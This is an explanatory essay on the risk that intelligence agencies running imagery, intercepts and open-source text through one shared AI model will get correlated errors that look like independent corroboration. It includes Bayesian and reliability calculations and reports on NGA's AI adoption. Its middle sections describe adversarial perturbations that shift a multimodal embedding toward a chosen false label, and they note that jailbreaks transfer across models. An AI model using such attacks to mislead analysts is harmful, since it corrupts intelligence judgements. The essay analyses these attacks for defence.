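# Shared AI Models Across Intelligence Disciplines and the Risk of Common-Mode Failure

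## What did separate disciplines protect against, and what is a shared backbone?

Intelligence agencies divide their collection work into disciplines by source, such as photographs and radar pictures, intercepted communications, human informants, and published material. Analysts have long trusted a finding more when several disciplines support it separately, because a camera and a telephone intercept rarely go wrong for the same reason. That trust assumes that the disciplines stay separate from the source to the finished report. In recent years developers have built AI models that process images, sound and text together, as well as pretrained components that one organisation can reuse for many jobs. If an agency runs several disciplines through one such model, a single flaw in it or attack on it may corrupt several reports that look independent. Engineers call it common-mode failure when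 one cause makes several supposedly separate channels fail together.

Researchers have tested flaws in public models and attacks on them in detail, but agencies publish little about how they build models into their own work. Much of what outsiders can say about how intelligence agencies use models is therefore inferred from experiments on public models.

### The disciplines, and the old argument for keeping them apart

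*What is Intelligence?*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists six US intelligence disciplines. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. Imagery intelligence comes from optical photographs, radar and electro-optical sensors. Geospatial intelligence combines imagery with maps and other location data. Measurement and signature intelligence uses technical measurements of a target's physical attributes to detect and identify it. Human intelligence comes from people, mostly through overt collectors such as military attachés, but also through spies. Open-source intelligence uses publicly available information. Some finished reports use only one discipline, while "all-source" reports use every type of intelligence available.

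Counting disciplines gives only a rough count of independent checks. Geospatial intelligence uses imagery, so an imagery report and a geospatial report about the same site may rely on the same photograph.

The classic argument for having many disciplines comes from the physicist R. V. Jones, in *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at CIA headquarters about building up Britain's scientific intelligence in the Second World War. He compared an intelligence system to a human head, which learns about the world through sight, sound, smell and touch. An opponent can try to block these channels, or can send false signals into as many of them as possible, preferably signals that agree with one another. Jones advised adding channels and making each one more sophisticated, so that a forger fails to match the genuine signal. Writers on military deception use the name "Jones' Dilemma" for the point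 about numbers, that deception generally gets harder as the target gains sources to check the story against.

The same talk includes a case in which many reports did not help. Britain left intelligence on chemical warfare to its own experts at Porton, who dismissed reports that the Germans had something called nerve gas. Jones thought this was probably because the materials were new and nobody at Porton knew how they behaved. Reports from additional sources would have gone to the same experts, who would still have lacked that knowledge. He recommended treating expert opinion as one more channel, weighing it with the others and investigating it just as hard when it contradicted them.

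Jones also warned that a source who hears too much about what the agency already knows may unconsciously colour later reports to match. Two sources given the same briefing could then agree only because of that briefing.

Separating the disciplines protected well against a blocked sensor, a fake in one channel, a lying informant or a mistake by one interpreter. But the channels always had something in common, and separation gave no protection against failures that came from what they shared.

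### A battery by the quarry

In an invented example, an agency wants to know whether an opponent has moved an air-defence battery, a group of missile launchers with the radar that guides them, into a disused quarry outside a small town. A satellite image of the quarry shows four long vehicles parked around a boxy one. In an intercepted telephone call, a man asks for diesel "for the launchers" to be delivered to the quarry road. On a local messaging channel, residents complain that soldiers have closed that road, and one describes lorries carrying large tubes.

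Each item is weak evidence on its own. The vehicles might be drilling rigs or inflatable decoys, the caller might be working from a script, and the residents might be repeating a rumour. Together they are much stronger, because an innocent explanation has to account for all of them, and a deceiver has to build decoys, stage a call and plant posts that agree on the place and date. The analyst should still ask whether the caller was only repeating what he had read on the messaging channel that morning.

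A careful agency would also want the radar's own emissions. Haigler (2012) describes signals intelligence on enemy air-defence radars as a source of targeting information for air campaigns, and notes that, combined with other disciplines, it can reveal the signatures of specific units or equipment. The quarry case leaves these emissions out at first because radio signals pose separate difficulties for a shared model.

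### From the sensor to the judgement

Jones remarked that every channel is a chain of links. At Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, radio operators took down enciphered messages and passed them to cryptographers. Other experts corrected transmission errors in the decrypted texts. A unit called Hut 3 then edited the texts and compared them with parallel information before sending them to users such as Jones. A stream is an entire chain like this, from one sensor or source, through processing, to a report.

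In the quarry case, the image stream starts when a camera collects light. Ground software turns the measurements into a picture. The picture is what the US intelligence community's primer *How the IC Works* calls raw intelligence, because nobody has examined it thoroughly yet. If the agency uses modern machine learning, the picture next goes into an encoder, the part of a model that turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Later steps, or downstream tasks, work only on the embedding. One might label the vehicles, another might search an archive for similar scenes, and a third might write a caption. An imagery analyst uses these outputs in a report, which goes to an all-source analyst who also has reports on the call and the posts.

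Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, write the machine-learning part of this chain as two steps. If *x* is the input, θ the encoder and φ the downstream task, then

e = θ(x), and y = φ(e),

where *e* is the embedding and *y* the result, such as a label or a sentence. Training a good encoder is expensive, so many developers take a ready-made one for θ and build only φ themselves.

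An encoder's training places the embeddings of similar inputs close together, so the embedding of a missile launcher photograph should be close to those of other launcher photographs. Developers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. A classifier can then label an input by finding the nearest reference point, such as "launcher" or "drilling rig", with no training of its own.

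The same property gives an attacker something to aim at. An adversarial perturbation is a small deliberate change, δ, to an input that makes a model misread it. In the attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker chooses a target *t*, for instance the words "drilling rig", and searches for the δ that makes

1 − cos(θ(x + δ), θ(t))

as small as possible, while keeping δ so slight that a person sees the original picture. The quarry photograph would still show launchers to a human eye, and its embedding would sit beside "drilling rig". An attacker who cannot get at the image file has to put the change into the scene, with paint or netting, which is a good deal harder.

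A stream can be independent of another stream at several places along this chain.

| Place | Satellite image | Intercepted call | Local posts | Effect of a shared backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics of the sensor | Reflected sunlight | Radio waves carrying speech | What residents saw and typed | None |
| Platform | Satellite | Intercept station | Telephones and a messaging service | None |
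| Processing software | Vehicle detector | Speech recogniser and translator | Text classifier | One model, or several with a common ancestor |
| Analyst | Imagery analyst | Linguist | Open-source analyst | Depends on whether each still examines the raw material |
| Reporting chain | Imagery agency | Signals agency | Open-source desk | None, unless the same model also drafts the reports |

Sharing a model removes the independence of the processing step. Previously, mistakes in the vehicle detector were unrelated to mistakes in the speech recogniser, because different people had built them from different data. With a shared model, cloud over the quarry still spoils the photograph without affecting the call, and a satellite fault still doesn't affect the messaging channel.

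How much that loss matters depends heavily on whether analysts examine the raw material. A linguist who listens to the recording can catch the transcription software's errors, but one who has time only for the transcript cannot check whether the man said "launchers". Similarly, an imagery analyst who opens only the pictures a model has flagged cannot tell what it missed in the others. Agencies adopt automatic processing largely because they collect more than people can look at, so the most automated streams are likely to be the ones where the fewest people check the processing.

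### Redundant parts with one flaw

Reliability engineers faced this problem long before neural networks. They duplicate critical parts so that the system survives the loss of one, but the calculated benefit holds only if the parts fail for unrelated reasons.

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other stood by to take over at once. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) found that the standby unit failed first and the active one failed for the same reason within the next 72-millisecond data cycle. Both units tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, and the number was too large to fit. The number reflected the rocket's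 horizontal velocity, which was much higher early in flight than on Ariane 4, the older rocket the software came from. Each unit treated the error as a hardware fault and shut itself down.

The routine had no purpose after lift-off. The engineers had kept it "for commonality reasons", and the Board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. They had found seven variables at risk of overflow but protected only four. Their reasons for leaving the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, turned out to be faulty. No one tested the units on the new rocket's trajectory. The Board also blamed a habit in the Ariane programme of designing only against random hardware failures. A second identical unit is a sensible protection against those failures but useless against a design error, so the rocket lost both units while their hardware still worked.

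The Board also reported that after the active unit failed, it put out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data and responded to by swinging the engine nozzles hard over. A downstream classifier is in a similar position because it produces a label from the list of numbers its encoder supplies, and a wrong embedding has the same format as a right one.

The comparison is limited because both Ariane units measured the same motion, so the condition that triggered the flaw reached both at once. The three streams in the quarry case carry quite different inputs, and a pattern of pixels that causes a model to err has no obvious counterpart in a telephone call. The model can make all three reports wrong together only if its flaw concerns the subject rather than the format, or if an attacker finds a way to put a harmful input into each stream. A subject flaw could arise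 if, for example, the model was trained on almost no examples of this type of launcher and so associates pictures, speech and text about it with mining equipment, much as the experts at Porton had no category for nerve gas. Engineers call the probability that all streams err together for one shared reason the common-mode probability, *c*. Even a small *c* can remove much of the value of a second report.

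### Three forms of sharing

A shared backbone is a pretrained model or encoder that processes more than one intelligence stream, or from which developers have derived the models for several streams. Most of the vocabulary for this idea comes from the Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). It introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks, and used "homogenization" for the convergence of many applications on a few such models. The report argues that homogenization gives great leverage, because any improvement in the foundation model reaches everything built on it, but that it also "creates single points of failure". An agency could end up with a shared backbone in three ways, which expose it to different risks.

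**In Form A, one general multimodal model processes every stream.** A modality is a kind of input data, such as image, audio or text, and a multimodal model accepts several. In the quarry case, the same model would describe the photograph, transcribe and translate the call, and summarise the posts. Public models can already do this. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) presents a single model for text, images, audio and video, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes another that covers the same inputs, with weights anyone can download. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* also states that its model matches same-sized Qwen models that handle only one modality. If that holds generally, it removes one practical reason for keeping specialised models, which was that they performed better.

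Even in form A, the disciplines do not share all of the processing. *OmniFocus* (2026), a paper on making these models more efficient to run, describes them as combining sight, sound and text in a single backbone but differing in how they organise audio and video before the data reach it. The early processing can therefore differ by modality. Sharing may also extend beyond the processing step. An agency with one capable model has good reason to let it draft the reports too, and perhaps the all-source summary. The same model would then produce both the three readings and the judgement that they agree.

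**Form B: separate encoders feed one shared embedding space.** Each modality keeps its own encoder, and training makes their outputs comparable. Zhang and colleagues use ImageBind and AudioCLIP as their main examples. Developers train such encoders by contrastive learning, which pulls together the embeddings of matched pairs, such as a picture of wolves and the word "wolves", and pushes mismatched ones apart. Modalities that were never paired in training also become aligned. Encoders trained on image–text and audio–text pairs will tend to put a picture of a dog near the sound of barking.

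In the quarry example, the photograph, the recording and the posts would each pass through a different encoder into one space, where a single search or classifier compares them all with one reference point for "air-defence battery". Mark Munsell, in The Cipher Brief (2025), proposed something close to this for US geospatial intelligence, in which a radar image, a photograph and a written report of the same tank would produce nearly the same list of numbers. A defect in the audio encoder need not exist in the image encoder, so form B preserves some independence that form A gives up. But all the streams share the reference points and the downstream tasks, so if the space puts "battery" in the wrong place, the mistake affects every stream.

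These two forms have begun to overlap. In *Gemini Embedding 2*, Choi and Duerig (2026) announced a Google model that maps text, images, video, audio and documents into one embedding space. The technical paper, also titled *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026), contrasts this "native" design with late fusion, which combines the modalities only at a late stage. A native system has the single model of form A and the common space of form B, so it is sensible to assume that it is exposed to the risks of both.

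**In Form C, each discipline copies one pretrained encoder and retrains it.** This retraining, called fine-tuning, continues the model's training on a smaller set of specialised examples. An imagery agency might fine-tune a public vision encoder on overhead photographs, while another office fine-tunes the same encoder on radar pictures. The copying can also cross disciplines in less obvious ways. Once software has transcribed the intercepted call into text, the signals agency may well start from the same language model that the open-source desk uses for its posts.

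From outside, the models in form C look independent. They have different names, owners and final training data, and they may run on unconnected networks. Bommasani and colleagues held that adapted models "blindly" inherit any flaw in the foundation. Their evidence at the time didn't support so strong a claim, since fine-tuning may weaken or remove a flaw, and whether it does is an empirical question. They had firmer evidence that by 2021 almost all the leading language-processing models descended from a handful of originals. Economics also favors a shared foundation because, as *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out, the cost of training a foundation model pays off only through repeated reuse. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists correlated failure among the consequences, and cites the finding that the same jailbreaks, prompts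 that get round a model's safety rules, work on different language models.

Real systems can combine the forms. The image encoder in ImageBind, a standard example of form B, started from the visual encoder of CLIP, an earlier image–text model. Zhang and colleagues note that image generators built for CLIP's embeddings can also run on ImageBind's. If an agency bought an ImageBind search tool from one company and a CLIP vehicle detector from another, both tools would derive from CLIP despite coming from different suppliers.

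Models related in this way can have a higher shared risk of failure that doesn't show up in tests of any single model. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured this shared risk by counting the distinct attacks needed to fool a given share of a group of models. They first trained three groups of classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. One group varied only in the random starting point of training, another also varied in training data and method, and the most diverse group varied in architecture as well. When attacks could change the images only slightly, fooling the most diverse group took substantially more separate attacks than fooling the others, and it kept its advantage as larger changes were allowed. Some of that gap may come from more robust individual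 models, since the most diverse group was also the most accurate.

Their next experiment addresses that doubt better. They took 20 models from the diverse group and trained them further on 240,000 digit images labelled by a single teacher model. Fooling 85% of the group then took substantially fewer attacks, but the attack success rate against individual models showed no comparable change. Handwritten digits are very different from satellite pictures and telephone calls, and all 20 models worked in one modality. But an agency that certified its imagery model and its text model separately, each against its own attacks, would be using the kind of test that failed to detect the change.

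## How much is a second report worth when one model processed both?

An analyst who has one report of a battery in the quarry and then receives another has to decide how far the new report should change the picture. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, answers this most simply in odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and each piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

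new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting the report if the battery is there, divided by the chance of getting it if the battery is not.

Suppose the analyst puts the chance of a battery at 10% before any report arrives, and each of the three streams detects a real battery 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. One positive report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. If the other two reports also multiply the odds by 18 each, the three together multiply them by 5,832, giving odds of 648:1 and a probability of about 99.8%.

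Multiplying in this way is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that when there is no battery and the imagery stream has given a false alarm, the chance of a false alarm from the intercepted call is still 5%. The reports will tend to agree because they describe the same quarry, and that is not a problem. If the second stream always repeated the first one's mistakes, its report would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would add no evidence. Two streams that share a model fall somewhere between full independence and full repetition.

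*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to Bayesian reasoning about forensic evidence, compares one very strong piece of evidence with ten weak ones of the same total weight. It measures weight as the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that weights can be added. It favours the ten weak pieces, because a doubt that would ruin the single strong one barely affects them. In one of its examples, someone draws a ball from one of two boxes and reports its colour, but lies whenever a die shows six. The possibility of a lie reduces the weight of a report of "white" from 1.1 to 0.58, so the likelihood ratio falls from about 13 to about 4.

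The preference for many weak pieces of evidence over one strong piece assumes that the doubts about each weak piece are independent. When one model has processed all the streams, the pieces share some of their doubt, and together they behave more like the single strong piece.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way of dividing errors into private and shared ones. Take a pump that fails to start once in every 100 attempts. Two such pumps should both fail once in 10,000 attempts if their failures are unrelated. The beta-factor model assumes instead that a fraction β of each pump's failures comes from causes that disable both, such as a flood or a bad batch of seals. With β at 10%, both pumps fail with probability

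0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011,

which is about eleven times the independent figure. Almost all of it comes from the shared part.

The nuclear industry did much of the early work on common-cause failures. In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen date the first guideline on modelling them to the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. The international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests the beta-factor model and sets out a method for estimating β. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, decides which components belong in one group by looking for similarities in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Three intelligence streams that use one model have little in common except the manufacturer, but that may be enough to put them in one group. The NRC also warns that uncertainty in common-cause estimates can lead analysts to overestimate the danger.

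For intelligence streams, the useful quantity is the common-mode probability, *c*. In the quarry case, a shared error can make all three streams report a battery that isn't there or miss a real one. For illustration, the calculations below assume that *c* is 2% for each type of error. This is fairly severe, because if the 5% false-alarm rate included the shared errors, they would make up 40% of all false alarms.

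### The quarry with a shared flaw

If there is no battery, all three streams can still report one in two ways. Either the shared flaw strikes, with probability *c*, or it does not and three private false alarms coincide:

P(three positives, no battery) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0201.

If the battery is there, the streams all report it only when the shared flaw stays away and each of them works:

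P(three positives, battery) = (1 − *c*) × 0.9³ ≈ 0.714.

The likelihood ratio falls from 5,832 to about 35.5, and the analyst's confidence falls from 99.8% to about 80%. Separate false alarms coincide in all three streams once in 8,000 cases, but the shared flaw occurs once in 50, so it causes more than 99% of the cases in which all three streams wrongly agree.

| Reports, all positive | Confidence if errors are independent | Confidence if *c* = 2% |
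|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 79.7% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 79.8% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 78.1% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 65.5% |

A second report is still worth having, since it raises confidence from 59% to 80%. A third adds a tenth of a percentage point. The first row differs between the columns because this calculation adds the shared errors to each stream's private ones. If the analyst instead keeps each stream's overall rates at 90% and 5% and counts the shared errors as part of them, one report again gives 67% and three give 81%, so the choice of method makes little difference.

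Agreement among streams can raise confidence only up to a fixed limit, however many streams agree. The numerator of the likelihood ratio is a probability, so it is at most 1. The denominator is at least *c*, because the shared flaw alone produces a unanimous false alarm with that probability. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/*c*, which is 50 when *c* is 2%. Starting from a 10% prior, confidence can reach at most about 85%, even if every stream has perfect detection and no private false alarms.

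Oddly, the table also shows confidence falling as more streams agree. Each stream misses a real battery 10% of the time, so ten working streams would all report it only about 35% of the time. The shared flaw, however, makes all the streams agree whenever it occurs. It is therefore a much better explanation for agreement among ten streams than for agreement among three.

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed this effect in archaeological evidence, legal evidence and the tests cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime. They found that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very difficult to achieve. Repeating a test shrinks the calculated error towards zero but does not change the chance that the whole procedure is flawed. They concluded that some analyses of the prime-number tests underestimate the false-negative rate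 by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

The limit applies to the likelihood ratio, so its effect depends on how likely the claim seemed beforehand. If the analyst thought there was a 50% chance of a battery, a ratio of 50 would raise confidence to 98%, and the lost confidence would change few decisions. If the prior was 1%, three independent reports would still raise it to 98%, but three reports with *c* at 2% would raise it to only 26%. A shared flaw therefore does the most harm when a report is unexpected, which is when agencies value corroboration most.

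### Whether the model is too harsh

The beta-factor model gives strange results when streams disagree, because it treats a shared flaw as always affecting every stream. If two of the three streams report a battery and the third reports nothing, the disagreement rules out the shared flaw, and confidence is 79%, almost the same as the 80% for unanimity. With four streams, three positives and one negative would give nearly 99%, far higher than four positives would.

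No sensible analyst would welcome a dissenting report for that reason, and the odd result comes partly from assuming that a shared flaw affects every stream. Rausand and Lundteigen also cover the binomial failure rate model, in which a shared event hits each component only with some probability. Suppose the flaw arises in 2% of cases as before but affects each stream with probability 80%. Three agreeing reports then give 88%, and two out of three give 65%. Unanimity is again worth more than a split, but still much less than independence would suggest. The binomial model probably fits separate encoders better, since a defect in one may not affect the others, while the beta-factor model is closer to the case of one general model that reads everything.

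A more serious objection is that *c* was never zero. Before any agency used a neural network, an opponent could have parked inflatable launchers, staged a telephone call and planted posts, and all three streams would have indicated a battery even with no processing errors. The loss from 99.8% to 80% therefore overstates the effect of the shared model alone. If deception and common rumours already gave a *c* of 1%, confidence was already down to about 89%, and a shared model that added another percentage point to *c* would reduce it to 80%.

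| *c* | Confidence after three positive reports | Limit on confidence, however many agree | Chance that all three miss a real battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | none | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 98.6% | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 94.0% | 95.7% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 88.8% | 91.7% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 79.8% | 84.7% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 60.6% | 69.0% | 5.1% |

The answer depends on which row applies, and testing each stream separately cannot settle that. An agency would need joint tests, in which all three streams examine the same sites and the truth is known. To be 95% sure that *c* for false alarms is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 empty sites without one unanimous false alarm. Few agencies are likely to have imagery, intercepts and local posts for that many sites. An agency that used a different model for each stream would still need these tests. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood,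 Popov and Strigini of research on differently built software, reports that the assumption that versions fail independently has proved untenable, and that the real degree of dependence is hard to assess.

### When all three streams see nothing

For concealment the calculation runs the other way. The last column of the table gives the chance that a real battery escapes all three streams. With independent errors this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. With *c* at 2% it is

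0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%.

Out of 1,000 real batteries, the agency would overlook about 21 instead of one.

The analyst sees a less alarming number, because most sites have no battery. After three negative reports, the chance that a battery is there is about 1 in 7,700 if the streams are independent, and about 1 in 360 if *c* is 2%. Both are small enough that the agency would probably move its satellites to other work, leaving it with no further evidence that could reveal a mistake. Unlike a false alarm, an all-clear usually doesn't lead people to look at the site more closely.

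Shared misses and shared false alarms may not be equally common. A model that has learned to associate this type of launcher with mining equipment will miss batteries in every stream, but this will not cause false alarms. An agency that measured *c* only on false alarms would learn little about concealment.

### An opponent chooses the moment

A value of *c* measured on ordinary errors is an average over the sites the agency tested. Even without an opponent, this average can mislead because shared errors tend to cluster by subject. If the model fails on 40% of sites with one new kind of launcher, and those sites make up 5% of the test, the overall figure could be only 2%, while the relevant figure for an analyst looking at that launcher is 40%.

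An opponent can deliberately make the streams' errors cluster. Suppose a large test on ordinary sites found no battery that all three streams missed. An opponent then finds a way to make the shared model overlook launchers in pictures, speech and text, and uses it at one hidden battery in four. All three streams now miss about 25% of the hidden batteries. After three negative reports, the chance of a battery is about 1 in 32, but an analyst relying on the test believes it is 1 in 7,700. The test measured ordinary errors correctly, but it included no attacks, so it could not measure how often they succeed.

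Computer security researchers have argued over how this affects the engineers' methods. In *Redundancy and diversity in security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) defend a probabilistic approach to security and show that some basic insights from reliability modelling carry over. They address the common claim that redundancy without diversity is useless against systematic attack, and that diversity itself is of doubtful value. Their position seems right for the quarry, because the defender doesn't know whether the opponent has a working attack, or whether it will work this time, and probability is a reasonable way to express that uncertainty. But the *c* that matters is the chance of a shared failure given that someone is trying to cause one, and a record of ordinary errors does not give that probability.

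Pictures, calls and posts reach the agency by different routes, and the opponent's attack has to get through each of them. Every use also risks exposing the attack, so a careful opponent might save it for something more important than one battery. These limits could keep *c* low under attack. Whether they do depends on how hard it is to build one attack that works on several kinds of input, which would have to be tested by experiment.

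### Curveball

Long before agencies could share AI models, the United States mistook dependent reports for independent ones when it assessed Iraq's biological weapons. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of US intelligence assessment, stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had such weapons. After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992, and they found no evidence of the mobile production plants the estimate described. In 2005 the presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb traced the claim about mobile plants mainly to one Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball.

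A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball and would not let the Americans question him themselves. It passed its notes to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent almost 100 reports from him around the intelligence community between January 2000 and September 2001. The estimate attributed the claim to multiple sources, but the three besides Curveball had supplied one report each, and none of them held up. One later recanted. The agencies had judged another a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and it went into the estimate. The commission also criticised the daily briefings to senior officials for giving an impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources. The CIA division chief who was warned that Curveball might be a fabricator thought little of it at first, because he assumed other streams of reporting supported the claim.

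The number of reports could not make up for the doubt about the man. If analysts had put the chance that he was inventing the story at one in five, the limit 1/*c* would have been 5, and all 100 reports together could have raised a prior of 10% to no more than 36%.

A report from a separate discipline is of little use if analysts explain it away, as they did with satellite images that contradicted Curveball. The images showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile plants used at one site, but analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports. The commission mostly blamed strong assumptions about Iraq, which made analysts too ready to believe him.

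Officials made the case public before they discovered the error. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, both major US inquiries concluded that Secretary of State Colin Powell's claim to the United Nations about Iraq's biological weapons rested on CIA data that came mainly from Curveball.

In that case, anyone who traced each report to its origin would have found the same man. In the quarry case, tracing the reports would lead to a satellite, an intercept station and some residents' telephones. These sources are separate, but the same software later processes what they collect, and a source line would not ordinarily mention it. An analyst trained to look for repeated sources could check all three reports properly and find nothing wrong.

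A shared model's errors also differ from those of a lying source. Curveball's central story was false in every report that repeated it, so exposing him discredited all of those reports. A model may be right about thousands of sites but wrong about one kind of launcher, and its good record elsewhere will make the wrong reports more persuasive.

A faulty model has one advantage over an unreliable human source. The photograph, the recording and the posts still exist after the model has misread them, so a person or a different model can examine them again, whereas the Americans had only Curveball's word for his story. To use that advantage, an agency has to know which reports relied on the faulty model. In 2005 the commission found that the intelligence community still had no electronic means of tracing which sources its finished reports had relied on. An agency would need a similar record of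 which model processed the material behind each report.

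## How far do intelligence agencies already share models?

No agency publishes a record of which model processed which report, if such records exist. Outsiders rely on testimony, speeches, contract announcements and a few opinion articles. By late 2026, these sources showed US agencies using AI on imagery, intercepted speech and open-source text, and turning to many of the same companies for it. The US imagery agency was also developing models that combine several kinds of data. None of the sources showed a single encoder in use across the disciplines. Officials seeking funding and companies selling products also have reason to exaggerate how far adoption has gone.

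### Imagery

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite pictures and map data for the US military and other parts of government. Its best-documented AI system is NGA Maven, which grew out of a Pentagon project that applied computer vision, which automatically recognises objects in pictures, to military imagery. Brett Markham (2026), the agency's deputy director, told a House subcommittee that Maven has more than 30,000 active users and over 40 tools from the armed services and regional commands. The commands report that it has cut the time to find an object by as much as 80% in some cases. Markham also estimated that automated tools do about 30% of basic analytic work.

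Maven is shared mostly within one discipline, but the sharing can still mislead someone who counts reports. Suppose two military commands each report launchers in the quarry, both working from the same Maven detection. A third office may count two reports, though both rest on one reading of one photograph.

The risk also depends on how often people look at the images themselves. SCSP, a think tank that wants faster AI adoption, complains in *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) that US agencies still rely mostly on people to examine imagery. Markham's figure is consistent with this, since it implies that analysts still do most of the basic work. If SCSP is right, the common-mode risk in imagery is smaller today than Maven's user numbers suggest.

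The agencies' reliance on shared models will probably grow. NGA's director, Lt. Gen. Michele Bredenkamp (2026), told Congress that the volume of data her agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. If analysts can examine only as many images as they do now, the share they see will fall to less than a third of today's.

The model also influences which images analysts see. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, told a conference in June 2026 that analysts have already run computer vision by the time they open an image, which helps them decide which images to look at. MeriTalk reported that the analysts' observations then go back into the AI systems to improve later analysis, which Baker called a "virtuous data cycle". This should improve the model on images that people open. But if the model misclassifies the launchers in the quarry as drilling rigs,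 the photograph may never reach an analyst who could correct the error. The agency would find such misses only by checking a sample of the rejected images.

The cycle is the foundation of a wider NGA plan, the AI "blueprint". Bredenkamp announced in May 2026 that the blueprint was nearly ready and would make NGA an "AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). She wants a "data agency" that uses several intelligence disciplines, and she promised that people would stay involved in the most important decisions. In June, Baker still described the blueprint as forthcoming.

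NGA was slow to integrate Maven at first. Poulson's *The next year of AI target analysis* reports that NGA official Trey Treadwell gave two reasons at a January 2025 event: Maven ran on a secret-level network while NGA worked mainly on a top-secret one, and NGA already had tools that overlapped with it. The agency has since set up a task force to compare its AI capabilities and reduce duplication, according to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*. Reducing duplication is reasonable, but two separately built tools for the same job also let an agency check one against the other, and reviewers assessing return on investment could easily count the second tool as waste.

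Models with no common ancestor can still share a source of error, such as their training labels. Poulson also described Sequoia, a $708 million NGA programme to label training data for Maven and for language models. Treadwell wanted to work on labelling with the Army, the Navy, the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, and he called it a "fool's errand" not to share. Labels are expensive, so there is a case for sharing them. In the digit experiment described earlier, however, further training on one teacher's labels made a varied group of models easier to fool together. Human labellers may have a weaker effect, but if a labelling guide put a new launcher in the wrong category, models at every agency that used the labels would learn the same mistake.

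### Munsell's proposal

NGA is also interested in models that cross disciplines. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* described multimodal models as a key area of development. Such a model can combine optical, radar and infrared images with text reports or signals metadata (data about a transmission, such as its time and place). A combined system can keep working when one source fails, for example by using radar when cloud blocks optical images. The article doesn't establish that NGA already runs text and signals data through such a model.

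Mark Munsell's article in The Cipher Brief goes much further. It proposes a shared embedding space, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Embedding Model, that would take in thermal images and map data as well as radar images, photographs and written reports. Munsell had been NGA's chief AI officer but left before he wrote the article. Greater St. Louis, Inc.'s *Ex-NGA Executive to Lead St. Louis’ Ecosystem into Its Next Chapter* announced his move to a regional technology project earlier in 2025. The article's references to July 2025 as "earlier this year" and to a White House initiative of "this past November" date it to December 2025. The proposal is his own, and neither Markham nor Bredenkamp mentioned it in their testimony the following spring.

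Munsell starts from AlphaEarth Foundations, a public Google DeepMind model that gives each small patch of the Earth's surface its own embedding. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, 2025) presented the model as a way to make accurate maps from few labels by drawing on multiple sources of measurement. Munsell considers it a proof of concept. One of the 64 numbers in each embedding turned out to respond to airports, although nobody had designed it to. He expects a model trained on NGA's much richer archive to develop similar numbers for military targets.

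Munsell makes a good case for the benefits. To find a certain kind of site today, an analyst needs either existing tags or a purpose-built classifier. With text and images in one space, the analyst could search the whole planet for places that match a sentence from a report. Comparing a factory's embeddings over time could show that it had started to emit heat before anyone noticed a visible change. Combining sensors in one model would also apply R. V. Jones's advice to add channels. Munsell argues that camouflage would then work less well, because a missile site hidden from an optical camera may still show up in thermal and radar data.

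The effect on corroboration depends on a choice that Munsell leaves open. In his main example, a tank, each kind of data produces its own embedding and training aligns them, which is form B. An analyst could still compare the radar embedding with the optical one and notice a gap between them. Elsewhere he calls for "fusion at the pixel level", with one embedding for every coordinate on Earth. The quarry would then have a single list of numbers, and the analyst could not tell from it what each sensor had contributed. That result should count as one report, however many sensors went into it.

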